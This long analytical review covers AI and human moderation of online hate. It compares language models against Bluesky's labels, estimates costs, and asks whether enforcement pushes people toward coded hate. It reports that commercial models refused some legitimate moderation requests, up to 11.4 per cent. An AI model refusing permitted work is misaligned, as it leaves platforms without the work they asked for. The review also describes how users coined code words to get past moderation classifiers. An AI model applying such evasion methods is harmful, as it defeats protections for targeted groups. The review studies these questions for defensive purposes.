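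Harmless posts that resemble violations, such as counter-speech that quotes abuse, are also much more likely to be removed by mistake. In the near-moderated group, Gemini's precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.87 imply that it flagged about one in nine harmless posts, compared with one in 65 in the random group.

### What the comparison with Bluesky leaves open

ModerationBench's main scores measure how well a model separates violating posts from harmless ones, whatever the violation, so the benchmark does not show how well any model detects hate. The violations include pornography, nudity, gore and self-harm, and a model could gain most of its lead on those. In the audit of Bluesky's 2025 labels, pornography, sexual content and nudity made up more than 90% of the 10.7 million post labels analysed.

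It also does not compare a multimodal model with a text classifier. Bluesky's automated service assigns labels based on Hive's scores for pictures. Hive also scores hate imagery, but none of the automated rules that Majumdar and colleagues list uses those scores. Human moderators apply the labels for intolerance, rudeness and threats. According to the audit, the median labeling delay was 7.1 seconds for pornography and 8.4 days for rudeness.

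The deployed system for hate is therefore mostly a team of people who can't read every post. Software that processes every post, even a plain text classifier, might find more hate than they do. Majumdar and colleagues' comparison shows the value of wider coverage, but it can't show how much of the gain depends on using pictures or general knowledge.

The researchers and the models both judged each post without seeing the rest of its thread. That is a serious gap for hostile speech, because 96 per cent of the posts that Bluesky labelled rude and 79 per cent of those it labelled threats were replies. The missing context could have caused errors in the human labels as well as in the models' verdicts.

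The benchmark also leaves out video, audio and linked pages. CyberWell points out that hate can appear in comments, usernames and audio as well as in posts. Majumdar and colleagues didn't check whether the models' errors affect some groups more than others, and none of their annotators were expert moderators.

### Speed and cost

On a single high-end graphics processor, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with text and images per minute with the full policy, and about 61 with the definitions alone. The extra 2,800 words therefore slowed it by only about 20%. The choice of model and the presence of images affected speed more.

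Bluesky could probably run a general model on all its posts, although Sharma and Patil called it infeasible to run such models across the internet. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day. At 49 posts a minute, one processor handles about 70,000 a day, so about 53 could keep up with the average flow. The platform would need more for busy hours and video.

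Running the full policy prompt on the 4,000 posts cost about $41 with Gemini, or roughly one cent per post, and about $63 with GPT-5.6. At Gemini's rate, covering all of Bluesky would cost about $38,000 a day. Example-based prompts cost much more, because every request had to include dozens of labelled posts with their pictures. GPT-5.6 cost about $2,000 with typical examples, and Gemma 4 slowed to about ten posts a minute.

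Costs are much higher on larger platforms. People produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Checking 200 billion a quarter would take more than 31,000 processors at Gemma 4's speed, or cost $2 billion at Gemini's price. Meta runs its own models and wouldn't pay a competitor's retail price, but it has a strong reason to use smaller models or check only some posts.

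Human review may cost more than the computing. Gemini flagged about 33 of every 1,000 random posts, which would be about 120,000 a day on Bluesky. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take moderators about 1,000 hours a day, and nearly half would turn out to be harmless. A platform could let the model act without review, but the model would then mislabel tens of thousands of posts a day.

Commercial models also refuse some requests. Gemini refused up to 0.7 per cent of the moderated group when given the written policy, and 11.4 per cent when given the most similar posts as examples. The open models never refused when they had only the written policy.

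### Why the safety models did worse

Majumdar and colleagues also tested two models trained to screen conversations with chatbots. Llama Guard 4, using the list of harms from its training, reached an F1 of 0.14 on random posts, while Llama 4 Scout, the general model from the same family, reached 0.44 using Bluesky's policy. Llama Guard also flagged 15 per cent of the safe group, which consisted of posts from newspapers, universities and similar sources.

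Replacing that list with Bluesky's policy raised the model's F1 only to 0.24, and it still often failed to flag targeted insults and non-sexual nudity, which the policy covers. Training on one fixed list seems to have made the model less responsive to a new one, since the boundaries it learned remain in its weights whatever the prompt contains.

The other safety model, Shieldstral, was trained so that it could follow different policies. It caught 96 per cent of the violating random posts but flagged 34 per cent of all the random posts, for an F1 of 0.13. It may have flagged so many largely because it answered a separate question for each of ten kinds of harm, and one positive answer was enough to flag a post. If each question produced a false alarm on 4 per cent of harmless posts, independently of the others, about a third of harmless posts would be flagged. Mistral's general model did better,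 with an F1 of 0.35, but it has 24 billion parameters to Shieldstral's 3 billion, so safety training alone doesn't explain the difference.

### What Meta reports about hate

The only measured improvement that Meta credits to language models in its latest enforcement figures is a fall in adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of this content fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 because language models closed gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content became more prevalent on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to world events. The overview describes prevalence in most other areas as consistent and mentions no gain for hateful conduct.

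It also puts the precision of enforcement at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, averaged over all policies. This is much higher than Gemini's 0.55, but the comparison is loose. Meta can choose to act only on clear cases, and it doesn't publish recall, which would show how many violations it misses by doing so.

Prevalence, an estimate of how often people see violating content that is still up, is Meta's nearest substitute for recall. The estimate depends on who labels the sample. Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. In March 2026, it announced that AI would help measure prevalence from its next reports onwards. If similar models remove posts and count the violations that remain, hate in a code that neither model detects will be missing from both the removal and prevalence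 figures.

The "proactive rate" on the hateful conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* is the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. A high rate does not necessarily mean that the software finds most hate. If a platform has 100 hateful posts and removes nine that its software found and one that users reported, its proactive rate is 90 per cent, although 90 of the posts are still up.

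Since January 2025, Meta has relied less on finding hateful content itself and more on user reports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes a significant drop in the number of Facebook posts that Meta removed for hate. The company's March 2026 announcement lists terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams as the focus of its proactive work. Meta removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them.

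This policy limits what better models can do about coded hate. A dog whistle mostly reaches people who enjoy it or don't notice it, and neither group is likely to report it. A model that judges only reported posts can reduce wrongful removals, but it never processes coded posts that nobody reports.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta commits to comparing each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, and to monitoring the system afterwards. Experienced reviewers are a sensible standard for most violations, but they may miss the same coded language that the model misses, in which case their decisions would match and both be wrong.

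In October 2026 the Oversight Board asked the public how moderation by language models compares with moderation by classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, and how to test and audit such systems. It also asked for research on images, video, audio and languages with little online text. The Board's report will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so the Board may know more than has been published. Aswad and colleagues had already called for regular audits of the models' performance.

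### What a field test would need

Bluesky would be a practical place for a decisive test, because its posts and moderation labels are public. Researchers could run a multimodal model, with and without the pictures, and a trained text classifier on the live stream for some months, alongside Bluesky's own moderation service and without acting on the results. Each model would also receive the thread and the author's public profile if it could use them. Researchers would compare the systems at the same rate of wrong flags, which would have to be low enough for a platform to tolerate.

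Hateful posts that every system missed are hard to count. If one post in a thousand is hateful, annotators would have to label about 300,000 randomly chosen posts to find 300. It takes less labelling to sample flagged and unflagged posts at different rates and weight the results. Suppose the systems together flag 20,000 of a million posts. Annotators label 2,000 of these and find 70 hateful ones, which implies about 700 among all the flagged posts. They also label 20,000 of the 980,000 unflagged posts and find six. Each of those six represents 49 posts, so the systems missed about 294 hateful posts, and their combined recall is about 70 per cent.

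Six posts are too few to estimate recall precisely. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 52 to 87 per cent, even after people had labelled 22,000 posts. Sampling more heavily from unflagged posts that resemble known hate would help, as long as the researchers recorded each post's chance of being selected. Sampling from Majumdar and colleagues' near-moderated group finds missed violations efficiently, but without those selection probabilities it can't provide a platform-wide estimate.

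The annotators should include people who know the current codes. They should mark context-dependent hate separately, because an overall score that included slurs would hide how well the systems detect it. The researchers should also record how many people had viewed each post before each system flagged it, since a correct label after eight days does little for people who have already read the post.

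The test would favour the multimodal models if they found substantially more of the context-dependent posts than the text classifier did, without wrongly flagging more posts. If they did better mainly on nudity and open insults, a platform could get most of the benefit from cheaper tools.

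## Does moderation cause coded hate?

Coded hate is common on platforms that remove explicit hate, but that doesn't show that the removals caused it. To establish displacement, researchers would need evidence of three things:

1. *Substitution.* The same people post less explicit hate and more coded hate.
2. *Timing.* They change after a platform has acted against them, or has given them reason to expect that it will.
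3. *Causation.* They would not have changed otherwise.

Researchers have to measure substitution person by person, because the coded share of visible hate can rise without anyone changing how they write. Suppose a site carries 100 explicit and 50 coded hateful posts a week, and a new classifier removes 80 of the explicit ones. The coded share rises from a third to 71 per cent.

Timing doesn't prove causation either. A war or an election can increase hate of every kind in the same weeks that a platform steps up enforcement, so researchers also need to track similar users the platform didn't moderate.

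### A code made to defeat a filter

The clearest case of people inventing a code in reaction to moderation software began on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 22 September 2016. Google had announced machine-learning tools against trolling, and Twitter had similar plans. The plan, proposed in a thread on 4chan's politics board, was to use the names of technology companies in place of slurs, according to *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of that board. This was partly meant to sabotage the software, because if enough people used a company's name as a slur, the software would have to either let the abuse through or block an ordinary word.

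The researchers counted how often the words appeared on the board. One company's name rose to more than five times its normal rate that day and another nearly doubled. By 26 September the burst was over, though both names stayed somewhat more common than before. Use of the slurs that the names were supposed to replace did not noticeably change, so the board's users had added a code without giving up the slurs. They had little reason to give them up on 4chan, where slurs are routine, so any substitution would have happened on Twitter.

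On Twitter, the researchers counted only the campaign's hashtags, in a 1 per cent sample of public tweets. On the busiest day, the most popular hashtag appeared in five of the 3 million sampled tweets, or roughly 500 across the whole site. The code words may have been more common than the hashtags.

Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, write that racists adopted the code words to stay within platforms' abuse rules and to get past Google's Conversation AI, the research effort that produced Perspective. Starting on 23 September, they downloaded more than a million tweets containing the words and kept about 250,000 unique ones in English. They labelled 1,048 tweets as hateful and 951 as harmless, then trained a classifier to tell coded uses of a company's name from ordinary ones. The classifier was right 79 per cent of the time. They then ran it on another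 23,401 tweets and listed the accounts that had posted about four or more of the tweets it flagged.

The tweets support the idea that the code was meant to get past software, not to avoid human disapproval. Many combined it with far-right hashtags, and a common phrase used the code name for Jews in a call to gas them. The hostility was obvious to any reader, and the code hid only the word that a simple filter might look for.

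Magu and colleagues suspected that the people on their list followed one another or the same prominent accounts, but left testing this to later work. They found that code users tended to attack several groups at once: 9.6 per cent of the hateful tweets contained the code words for both Black people and Jews. A further check of the listed accounts found no new code words.

Use of the code on Twitter peaked around 4 October, which Magu and colleagues connect with the second presidential debate. That debate was on 9 October, and the vice-presidential debate was on 4 October. Either way, the peak seems to have more to do with the election campaign than with any change in moderation.

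This case is good evidence about motive, because the people who launched the code announced what they were reacting to. The timing is less clear, because they were reacting to an announcement and Perspective did not open to the public until 2017. There is no evidence of substitution on Twitter. Magu and colleagues collected tweets by searching for the code words, so their data can't show whether the same accounts had posted slurs earlier or continued to post them.

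### Where new codes come from

Antisemitic slang seems to spread from fringe forums to mainstream platforms, whereas codes invented mainly to get past moderation should arise mostly on sites that moderate strictly. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, traces several terms along this path. It uses about 305,000 posts that a language model had classified as antisemitic, collected from more than 15 platforms between September 2025 and March 2026. About a quarter came from 4chan, but Benzoni estimates that 4chan's true share was nearer 60 per cent, because the researchers kept only a fifth of what they had collected there.

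Four examples show how far different terms get:

- A family of compound slurs, built on a homophobic insult, has barely left 4chan, which accounts for nearly three quarters of its uses.
- An invented number that mocks the death toll of the Holocaust circulated on forums for years at a steady rate. In October 2023, as the war in Gaza began, its use on X jumped, while its use on 4chan stayed about the same.
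- A word for processed food started on 4chan as part of a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites feed everyone else rubbish. It spread to X, Reddit, YouTube and Bluesky in late 2025, partly through health and wellness creators, one of whom used it in 37 videos in six months.
- A suffix from misogynistic forums has become everyday slang for improving something as much as possible, and extremists now attach it to antisemitic words.

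Benzoni attributes the difference to deniability, since the food word sounds like ordinary internet slang, whereas nobody can pass off the compound slurs as harmless. Moderation might contribute to the same pattern, because mainstream platforms remove some slurs, and any post removed before the researchers collected it would be missing from their counts. In that case, people on 4chan would be coining words for their own reasons, and moderation on larger sites would let through the ones that look innocent.

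Filtering of this kind helps coded hate spread, but it isn't displacement. A nutrition enthusiast who picks up the food word from a video isn't using it in place of a slur, and many such people don't know where the word comes from.

The timing doesn't fit displacement well either. Use of the mocking number surged with a war, and the food word caught on among people who already distrusted the food industry. Benzoni does not compare the terms' use before and after a change in enforcement. He says regular users of 4chan's politics board who are also active on X spread this vocabulary, but 4chan has no user accounts, so researchers can't match a person's posts there with their posts on X.

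### Codes on TikTok

Two studies of TikTok come from VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism. In *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe examined comments on a single *Daily Mail* video about Elon Musk's speech and much-debated gesture at President Trump's inauguration. The video was posted in January 2025 and had 70 million views and 131,000 comments within days. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe sorted comments by hand into praise for Musk, responses in other languages, remarks that set insiders against outsiders, and far-right coded language.

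Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe argue that extremists use codes to evade moderation, but some of their findings suggest another purpose. Some commenters explained to others how to use the codes correctly. Doing that in public, under such a widely viewed video, would make it harder to hide from moderators, so it makes more sense as a way of welcoming newcomers. Commenters writing in German also referred directly to Hitler and Nazi Germany, so coded and open references appeared under the same video and the same rules.

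For VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026), Wyn Brodersen and Maik Fielitz collected 20,965 posts through 34 hashtags and coded 2,446 of them by hand. About 3 per cent were unambiguously antisemitic, and another 19 per cent were ambiguous, using allusions, number codes or wordplay that could be read as antisemitic.

That ratio describes the posts still on TikTok when the researchers collected them, after the platform had removed whatever it had caught. Those removals alone could have produced the ratio, so it is weaker evidence than if it covered everything people had written. The sample also excluded posts with 500 views or fewer, and Brodersen and Fielitz stress that it isn't representative of TikTok.

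The ambiguous posts also tended to reach more people. The explicit posts had a median of about 1,800 views, and the top quarter had more than about 16,500. The top quarter of the ambiguous posts had more than 27,000, and a few had millions. So anyone who wants an audience has a reason to be ambiguous even if TikTok removes nothing. But moderation could also have contributed to this gap, if TikTok recommended explicit posts less often or removed some before they gathered many views.

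### What people expect, and what records of removals show

People who know online abuse well expect some users to get round any filter. For *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) held design workshops with 18 people in the winter of 2021–22. The participants were researchers in interaction design, experts on online hate and bullying, volunteer moderators, and people who had sent harmful messages and regretted it. Their task was to design a phone keyboard that would warn users when they typed something toxic.

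All four groups thought determined users would find a way round the keyboard. One participant said such users wouldn't install it. An expert imagined users testing which combinations of words went undetected, and another thought anyone annoyed by repeated warnings might send a voice message instead.

The workshop participants were predicting reactions to an imaginary product, and none of them was recruited as a committed propagandist. They also expected reactions to vary widely between users. They thought a warning might help people who had not realised their words were hurtful, including those who repeat dog whistles without knowing what they mean, and that people who lash out in anger might later regret it. By their account, most substitution would come from a small, organised minority.

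When Twitter tried a similar warning, users deleted 9 per cent of the tweets concerned and revised 22 per cent, according to an earlier study that Warner and colleagues cite. Revision is the point at which users would switch to coded language, but the percentages don't show whether a revised tweet was kinder or made the same attack in words that the software doesn't recognise.

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* comes closest to observing users replace moderated wording with coded wording. After the platform masked their messages, 94 users kept adjusting their wording to get later ones through. However, the study covers rule-breaking in general and has no comparison group of users whose messages weren't masked.

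Larger records of removals follow the right people but don't record the right behaviour. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, traced 9.3 million Reddit users before and after moderators removed something they had posted, for reasons ranging from formatting mistakes to harmful content. They sorted the users' later behaviour into self-censorship (posting much less), resistance (having an unusually large share of later posts removed) and compliance, which is the absence of both:

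$$P(\text{compliance}) = (1 - P(\text{self-censor})) \times (1 - P(\text{resistant}))$$

Someone could post 20 times before the removal and 20 times after it, replacing every slur in the later posts with a code that the moderators didn't recognise. This person would have no further removals. Under the study's formulas, the probability of self-censorship would be about 7 per cent and the probability of resistance close to zero, so the person would count as 93 per cent compliant, the same score as someone who had sincerely reformed.

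### Other reasons to write in code

People used coded language about race and religion long before platforms had classifiers. Kruk and colleagues searched speeches in the US Congress from 1900 to 2023 for known dog whistles, using GPT-4 to separate coded uses from ordinary ones. Their earliest example dates from 1 June 1900. The number of examples rises sharply after 1960, and racist dog whistles peak in years with major debates on welfare and tax, such as 1996.

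The search started from a modern glossary of 340 dog whistles, so it would miss codes that had fallen out of use before anyone compiled the list, which could exaggerate the rise. The researchers checked a sample of 400 examples by hand and found that about 15 per cent were not coded uses in the glossary's sense, so the earliest examples are less certain than the broad pattern.

Political scientists attribute that pattern to a change in what the public would accept. As open racism became less respectable during the civil rights era, politicians who wanted to appeal to racial resentment turned to language whose racial meaning they could deny. Ronald Reagan, for example, told stories about welfare cheats and pointed out that he never mentioned race.

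This history supports the displacement argument by making it plausible that people move to codes when open hostility has consequences for them, such as a deleted post or a suspended account. But it also shows that public disapproval is enough to produce codes without any enforcement by a platform, so a researcher who finds codes on a moderated site can't assume that moderation caused them.

Deniability still works in much the same way. In February 2026 a local politician from the far-right party Alternative for Germany shared a video that combined allusions to Hitler and to Jews with the old myth that elites drink children's blood. Brodersen and Fielitz report that, after an outcry, she said she had not recognised any of the references. Benzoni reports that a candidate for governor of Florida who had used the food word about school meals first claimed ignorance, then said he had used it because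 it was funny. Both were defending themselves to the public rather than to a platform's moderators.

Matthias Becker told Hendrix that implicit hate is common in politically moderate settings, which fits this explanation. Becker's earlier project on antisemitism in mainstream online discussion produced more than 300,000 annotated comments in English, French and German.

UC Irvine's *Kopstein study maps link between explicit and implicit antisemitic content* (2025) reports that more than a third of the users in two Reddit communities expressed antisemitism in implicit terms. Jeffrey Kopstein, one of the researchers, argues that such language also carries antisemitic ideas to receptive new audiences. A measure like this counts people rather than posts, so repeating it for the same users over time could help test whether they switch from explicit to coded hate.

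Humour alone can also make a code spread. The most common hashtag in Brodersen and Fielitz's collection refers to a myth about an Aryan civilisation inside a hollow earth. People compete to make ever more absurd videos about it, and much of the fun comes from outsiders not understanding them. Some include references that play down the Holocaust. Brodersen and Fielitz think irony drives the trend rather than disguising the ideology. If they are right, people would keep making these videos even if TikTok stopped moderating.

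The same person may use a code because it's funny, because friends use it and because it doesn't get deleted. The useful question is how much less coded hate there would be if avoiding deletion were no longer a reason to use codes.

### Which conditions the evidence meets

No body of evidence meets all three conditions. The 2016 code comes closest on causation, because its inventors named the software they meant to defeat, and the Roblox messages come closest on substitution and timing. Neither shows people giving up explicit hate in favour of coded hate. The TikTok and slang studies have no enforcement date from which to measure change, and much of what they found could well be explained by a desire for belonging, deniability or humour.

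Moderation plausibly causes some coded hate, especially among organised people who know how the filters work. It probably also helps innocent-looking terms outlast open slurs on large platforms. There is little support for the stronger claim that coded hate is mostly a by-product of enforcement, and the Congressional record and the origins of new slang are both evidence against it.

### A study that could settle it

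A platform could test all three conditions by tightening enforcement on some accounts before others. It would take accounts that had recently posted explicit hate and choose at random which came under the stricter rules first. The rest would follow some months later and serve as the comparison group until then. The delay is easier to justify because all the accounts would end up under the stricter rules.

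Experiments on this scale are practical. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users, but they randomised what people saw, not whose posts the platform acted on.

The platform would save everything the chosen accounts tried to post, including what it removed, because otherwise deleting slurs would look the same as users writing fewer of them. People who know the current codes would then label a random sample of the posts without knowing which group an account was in or when it had posted.

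Suppose the average account posted the following amounts of hate each month:

| Group | Type of post | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules | Explicit | 10 | 4 |
| Stricter rules | Coded | 4 | 7 |
| Old rules | Explicit | 10 | 9 |
| Old rules | Coded | 4 | 5 |

Under the stricter rules, explicit posts fell by six and coded posts rose by three, which would suggest a displacement rate of 0.5. But the comparison group also changed a little, perhaps because of something in the news. Subtracting its changes leaves five explicit posts given up and two coded posts gained because of the rules:

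$$\text{Displacement rate} = \frac{3 - 1}{6 - 1} = 0.4$$

People copy codes from one another, which could bias the comparison. If accounts under the stricter rules invented a code and accounts under the old rules picked it up, coded posts would rise in both groups and the study would underestimate displacement. Randomising whole communities, or clusters of accounts that often interact, would reduce this bias.

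A third group could have its posts removed without notice. People who don't know a post was removed have no reason to disguise the next one, so a rise in coded posts only among people who were notified would suggest deliberate evasion. Comparing what the same people write in private groups and on public pages would help measure how much deniability motivates coded posts, since it should matter more in front of strangers.

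The researchers would also need volunteers from each group to share what they post elsewhere, since a user who stops posting may have moved to another site.

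## Does enforcement reduce hate or only the hate that is detected?

The evidence comes from studies that compare what people posted with and without enforcement. Most of these studies count hate with software. If enforcement leads people to write hate that the software misses, the studies will overstate the fall in hate.

### Facebook's deletion threshold

The Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues is the strongest evidence that enforcement changes behaviour. It covers 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. Comparing people whose comments Facebook had deleted with everyone else would have been misleading, because people who write threats differ from people who don't. The researchers avoided this problem by basing their comparison on how Facebook's software makes decisions.

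A classifier scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment, so readers see it only if they choose to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes it and warns the author. Comments just above and just below the higher threshold are similar, but Facebook is far more likely to delete the ones above, so near that threshold it is almost as if Facebook deleted comments at random.

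For each user, the researchers:

1. found the first comment that scored within 0.05 of the deletion threshold
2. counted the user's comments and posts over the next one to four weeks, and how many of them Facebook hid or deleted
3. measured how sharply that second count changed at the threshold, giving most weight to the comments closest to it
4. divided the change by the jump in the chance of deletion at the same point.

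The last step is necessary because the threshold isn't absolute. Facebook may delete a lower-scoring comment after a user reports it, and another system may protect a higher-scoring one. Statisticians call this a fuzzy regression discontinuity design:

$$\text{effect of deletion} = \frac{\text{jump in later violations}}{\text{jump in the chance of deletion}}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20 to 70 per cent and lowers later violations by 0.06 per user. Deletion then prevents 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12 violations per user.

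The researchers repeated the procedure for threads, starting from the first comment in each thread that was near a threshold. The table shows the main results. "Violations" are comments that Facebook later hid or deleted.

| Action | Who or what | Follow-up | Change in comments | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Threads with up to 20 comments | Rest of thread | -13.2 | -0.95 |
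| Deletion | First-time offenders | 7 days | -4.6 | -0.12 |
| Deletion | First-time offenders | 28 days | -2.0 (not significant) | -0.19 |
| Deletion | Repeat offenders | 28 days | -9.8 (not significant) | -0.28 |
| Hiding | Threads with up to 20 comments | Rest of thread | +0.7 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Hiding | First-time offenders | 28 days | -0.4 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |

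Deletion cut later violations by about half among first-time offenders. Those just below the threshold made about 13 comments in the following week, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 comments per person. Part of the drop in violations came from people commenting less, an effect that had faded after four weeks.

Deletion reduced violations in threads more by shortening conversations than by lowering the number of violations per comment. Short threads just below the deletion threshold went on to receive an average of 27.7 comments and 1.5 violations. Deletion cut the comments by 48 per cent and the violations by 63 per cent, so violations per comment fell by about 30 per cent.

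Hiding a comment made no measurable difference. One possible reason is that Facebook warns people when it deletes a comment, and this warning may be what changes their behaviour. The researchers suggest that hiding might have more effect at a different threshold. They also note that the study may understate the effect of deletion because it compares deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing.

The null result for hiding is consistent with the Nextdoor trials, in which Grüning and Katsaros found that filtering offensive content changed its visibility but not users' behaviour. However, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw less toxic content on Facebook and Twitter also posted less of it.

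### How software can overstate the fall

The Facebook study counts only the violations that Facebook acts on, so a switch to coded language can look like compliance. In an invented example, people write 1,000 explicit hateful posts and no coded ones before a crackdown, then 600 explicit posts and 300 coded ones after it. If the software has a recall of 0.8 on explicit posts and 0.1 on coded ones, it detects 800 posts before the crackdown and 510 (480 + 30) after it. Detected hateful posts fall by about 36%, while the total number falls by only 10%.

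| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit posts | 1,000 | 600 | -40% |
| Coded posts | 0 | 300 | |
| All hateful posts | 1,000 | 900 | -10% |
| Detected posts | 800 | 510 | -36% |

People wrote 400 fewer explicit posts but 300 more coded ones, a displacement rate of 75 per cent. Detected hate fell more than three times as much as actual hate.

More generally, if people give up a share $x$ of their explicit posts, the displacement rate is $d$, and the software's recall is $r_e$ on explicit posts and $r_c$ on coded ones, then

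$$\text{detected fall} = x\left(1 - d\,\frac{r_c}{r_e}\right), \qquad \text{actual fall} = x(1-d).$$

With the recalls in the example, the software would show a fall of 40 per cent if nobody switched to code, and still 35 per cent if people replaced every explicit post with a coded one. A large measured fall is therefore almost no evidence against displacement unless the software detects coded hate about as well as explicit hate. A recall of 0.1 on coded posts is plausible, since Twitch's AutoMod caught only 6 or 7 per cent of two collections of implicit hate.

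The halving of violations on Facebook could therefore conceal a good deal of displacement, though Facebook also acts on users' reports, and people may recognise a veiled threat that the classifier misses. The fall in violations among bystanders in short threads is also hard to explain as evasion. But the study concerns threats, not hate speech, and it measures the effect only for comments near the threshold, whose authors may be easier to deter than committed propagandists.

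### Bans on whole communities

In 2015 Reddit banned five communities for harassment. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) found that many members of two of them left Reddit and that those who stayed used far fewer hate terms. A count of known terms would miss members who had switched to new words.

Reddit closed about 2,000 more communities in June 2020. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) followed 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular ones for seven months before and after the closures, and compared them with regulars of three large communities that stayed open. In the closed communities, 15.6 per cent of these members stopped commenting elsewhere on the site, compared with 1.8 per cent of regulars in the open ones.

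Those who stayed became only 4.1 per cent less toxic on average, and 5 per cent of users became more than 70 per cent more toxic. Most of that 5 per cent did not post more or attract more attention. Toxicity scores detect some politely worded hostility, but switching to innocent-looking coded language would lower a user's score, so some of the small average improvement could reflect a change of vocabulary.

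A ban may also move hate to another site. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) compared two communities' last 120 days on Reddit with their first 120 days on websites they set up themselves. In 2017, Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their loneliness, and in 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, from posting.

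When the two communities moved from Reddit to new sites, the number of people posting fell from about 80,000 to 38,500 for The_Donald and from 18,000 to 2,300 for Incels. The researchers estimate that the moves significantly reduced posting in both communities, although the raw total for Incels rose from about 358,000 posts and comments to 411,000. Users posted more often on the new sites mainly because it was the keenest members who moved. Members whom the researchers could match by username posted less than they had on Reddit.

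The_Donald's members also became more toxic after the move, while changes among Incels were mostly not significant. The researchers also counted words such as "we" and "they", and measured hostility in posts about groups each community was preoccupied with, such as "leftists". These measures can detect hostility without slurs, although ordinary political arguments also use "we" and "they" often. Some of the increase in toxicity may be coded hostility becoming explicit, since people on their own website no longer need to watch their language.

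Moving to a fringe site doesn't always make people more hostile. Mekacher and colleagues, whose work Cima and colleagues review, found that politically polarised users were less toxic on Gettr than on Twitter, probably because they met fewer opponents there. The clearest effect of a ban is that fewer people take part, which limits how many newcomers a community can reach.

### Germany's law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required platforms with more than two million users in the country to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a report or risk fines of up to €50 million. It became law in October 2017, and the penalties took effect in January 2018.

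Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected 811,332 tweets containing the German word for refugee and scored their toxicity with Perspective. After the law, the tweets of the most toxic quarter of users became 19 per cent less toxic relative to other users' tweets. Among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), the fall was about 5 per cent.

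The smaller figure is safer to rely on. The researchers identified the most toxic users by their scores before the law, and people who score unusually high in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next. Their scores would probably have fallen as soon as the selection period ended, even without the law. Comparing AfD followers with other users avoids this problem.

Twitter's archive contained only the tweets that were still up, so some of the measured fall in hate came from removal. Jiménez Durán and colleagues say the effects of removal and deterrence cannot be separated.

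The paper illustrates the fall in toxicity among the most toxic users as roughly the difference between "refugee scum must be removed from Germany" and "these refugees should get out of Germany". Both sentences make the same demand, but the second drops the insult. These users also tweeted more about refugees after the law, so average toxicity may have fallen partly because people made the same argument in milder words. Perspective still scored the milder sentence at 0.84, so it can detect some hate without slurs, though probably not an unfamiliar code.

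*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared German right-wing Twitter users with similar users mostly in Austria, where the law didn't apply. It analysed about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion. The average score for attacks on people's identity fell by 2.6 points out of 100 relative to the comparison group. The number of tweets scoring above 80 fell by 11 per cent, or about one fewer per user every three months. Tweets on other topics did not change.

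That result depends heavily on what happened outside Germany. The average raw identity attack score fell from 59.9 to 57.4 in Germany but rose from 52.8 to 58.6 in the comparison group, so most of the raw difference comes from growing hostility outside Germany. The adjusted estimate is much smaller. Some of the difference could reflect events in Austria rather than the German law. The study also includes only tweets still online when the researchers collected them in May 2020.

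Andres and Slivko attribute the fall to self-censorship. But they describe a field experiment by Jiménez Durán (2022) that found no sign of self-censorship among users whose tweets Twitter had deleted. In that experiment, Twitter deleted only 3.5 per cent of the hateful tweets that the researcher reported and 2.1 per cent of the others. Since so few users had tweets deleted, general awareness of the law may have influenced people more than deletions did.

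### When platforms loosen the rules

If strict enforcement pushes people into coded language, looser enforcement should let some of them return to slurs, so explicit hate would rise and coded hate would fall. If the invented example were reversed, detected hate would rise by 57 per cent but actual hate by only 11 per cent.

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) measured hate on Twitter, now X, from January 2022 to June 2023. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and most of its staff left, including many who worked on safety. The researchers searched for posts containing slurs and kept those that Perspective rated as highly toxic. Hateful posts rose by about 50 per cent after the purchase, while ordinary posts rose by 8 per cent. Posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260 per cent, and likes on hateful posts rose by 70 per cent.

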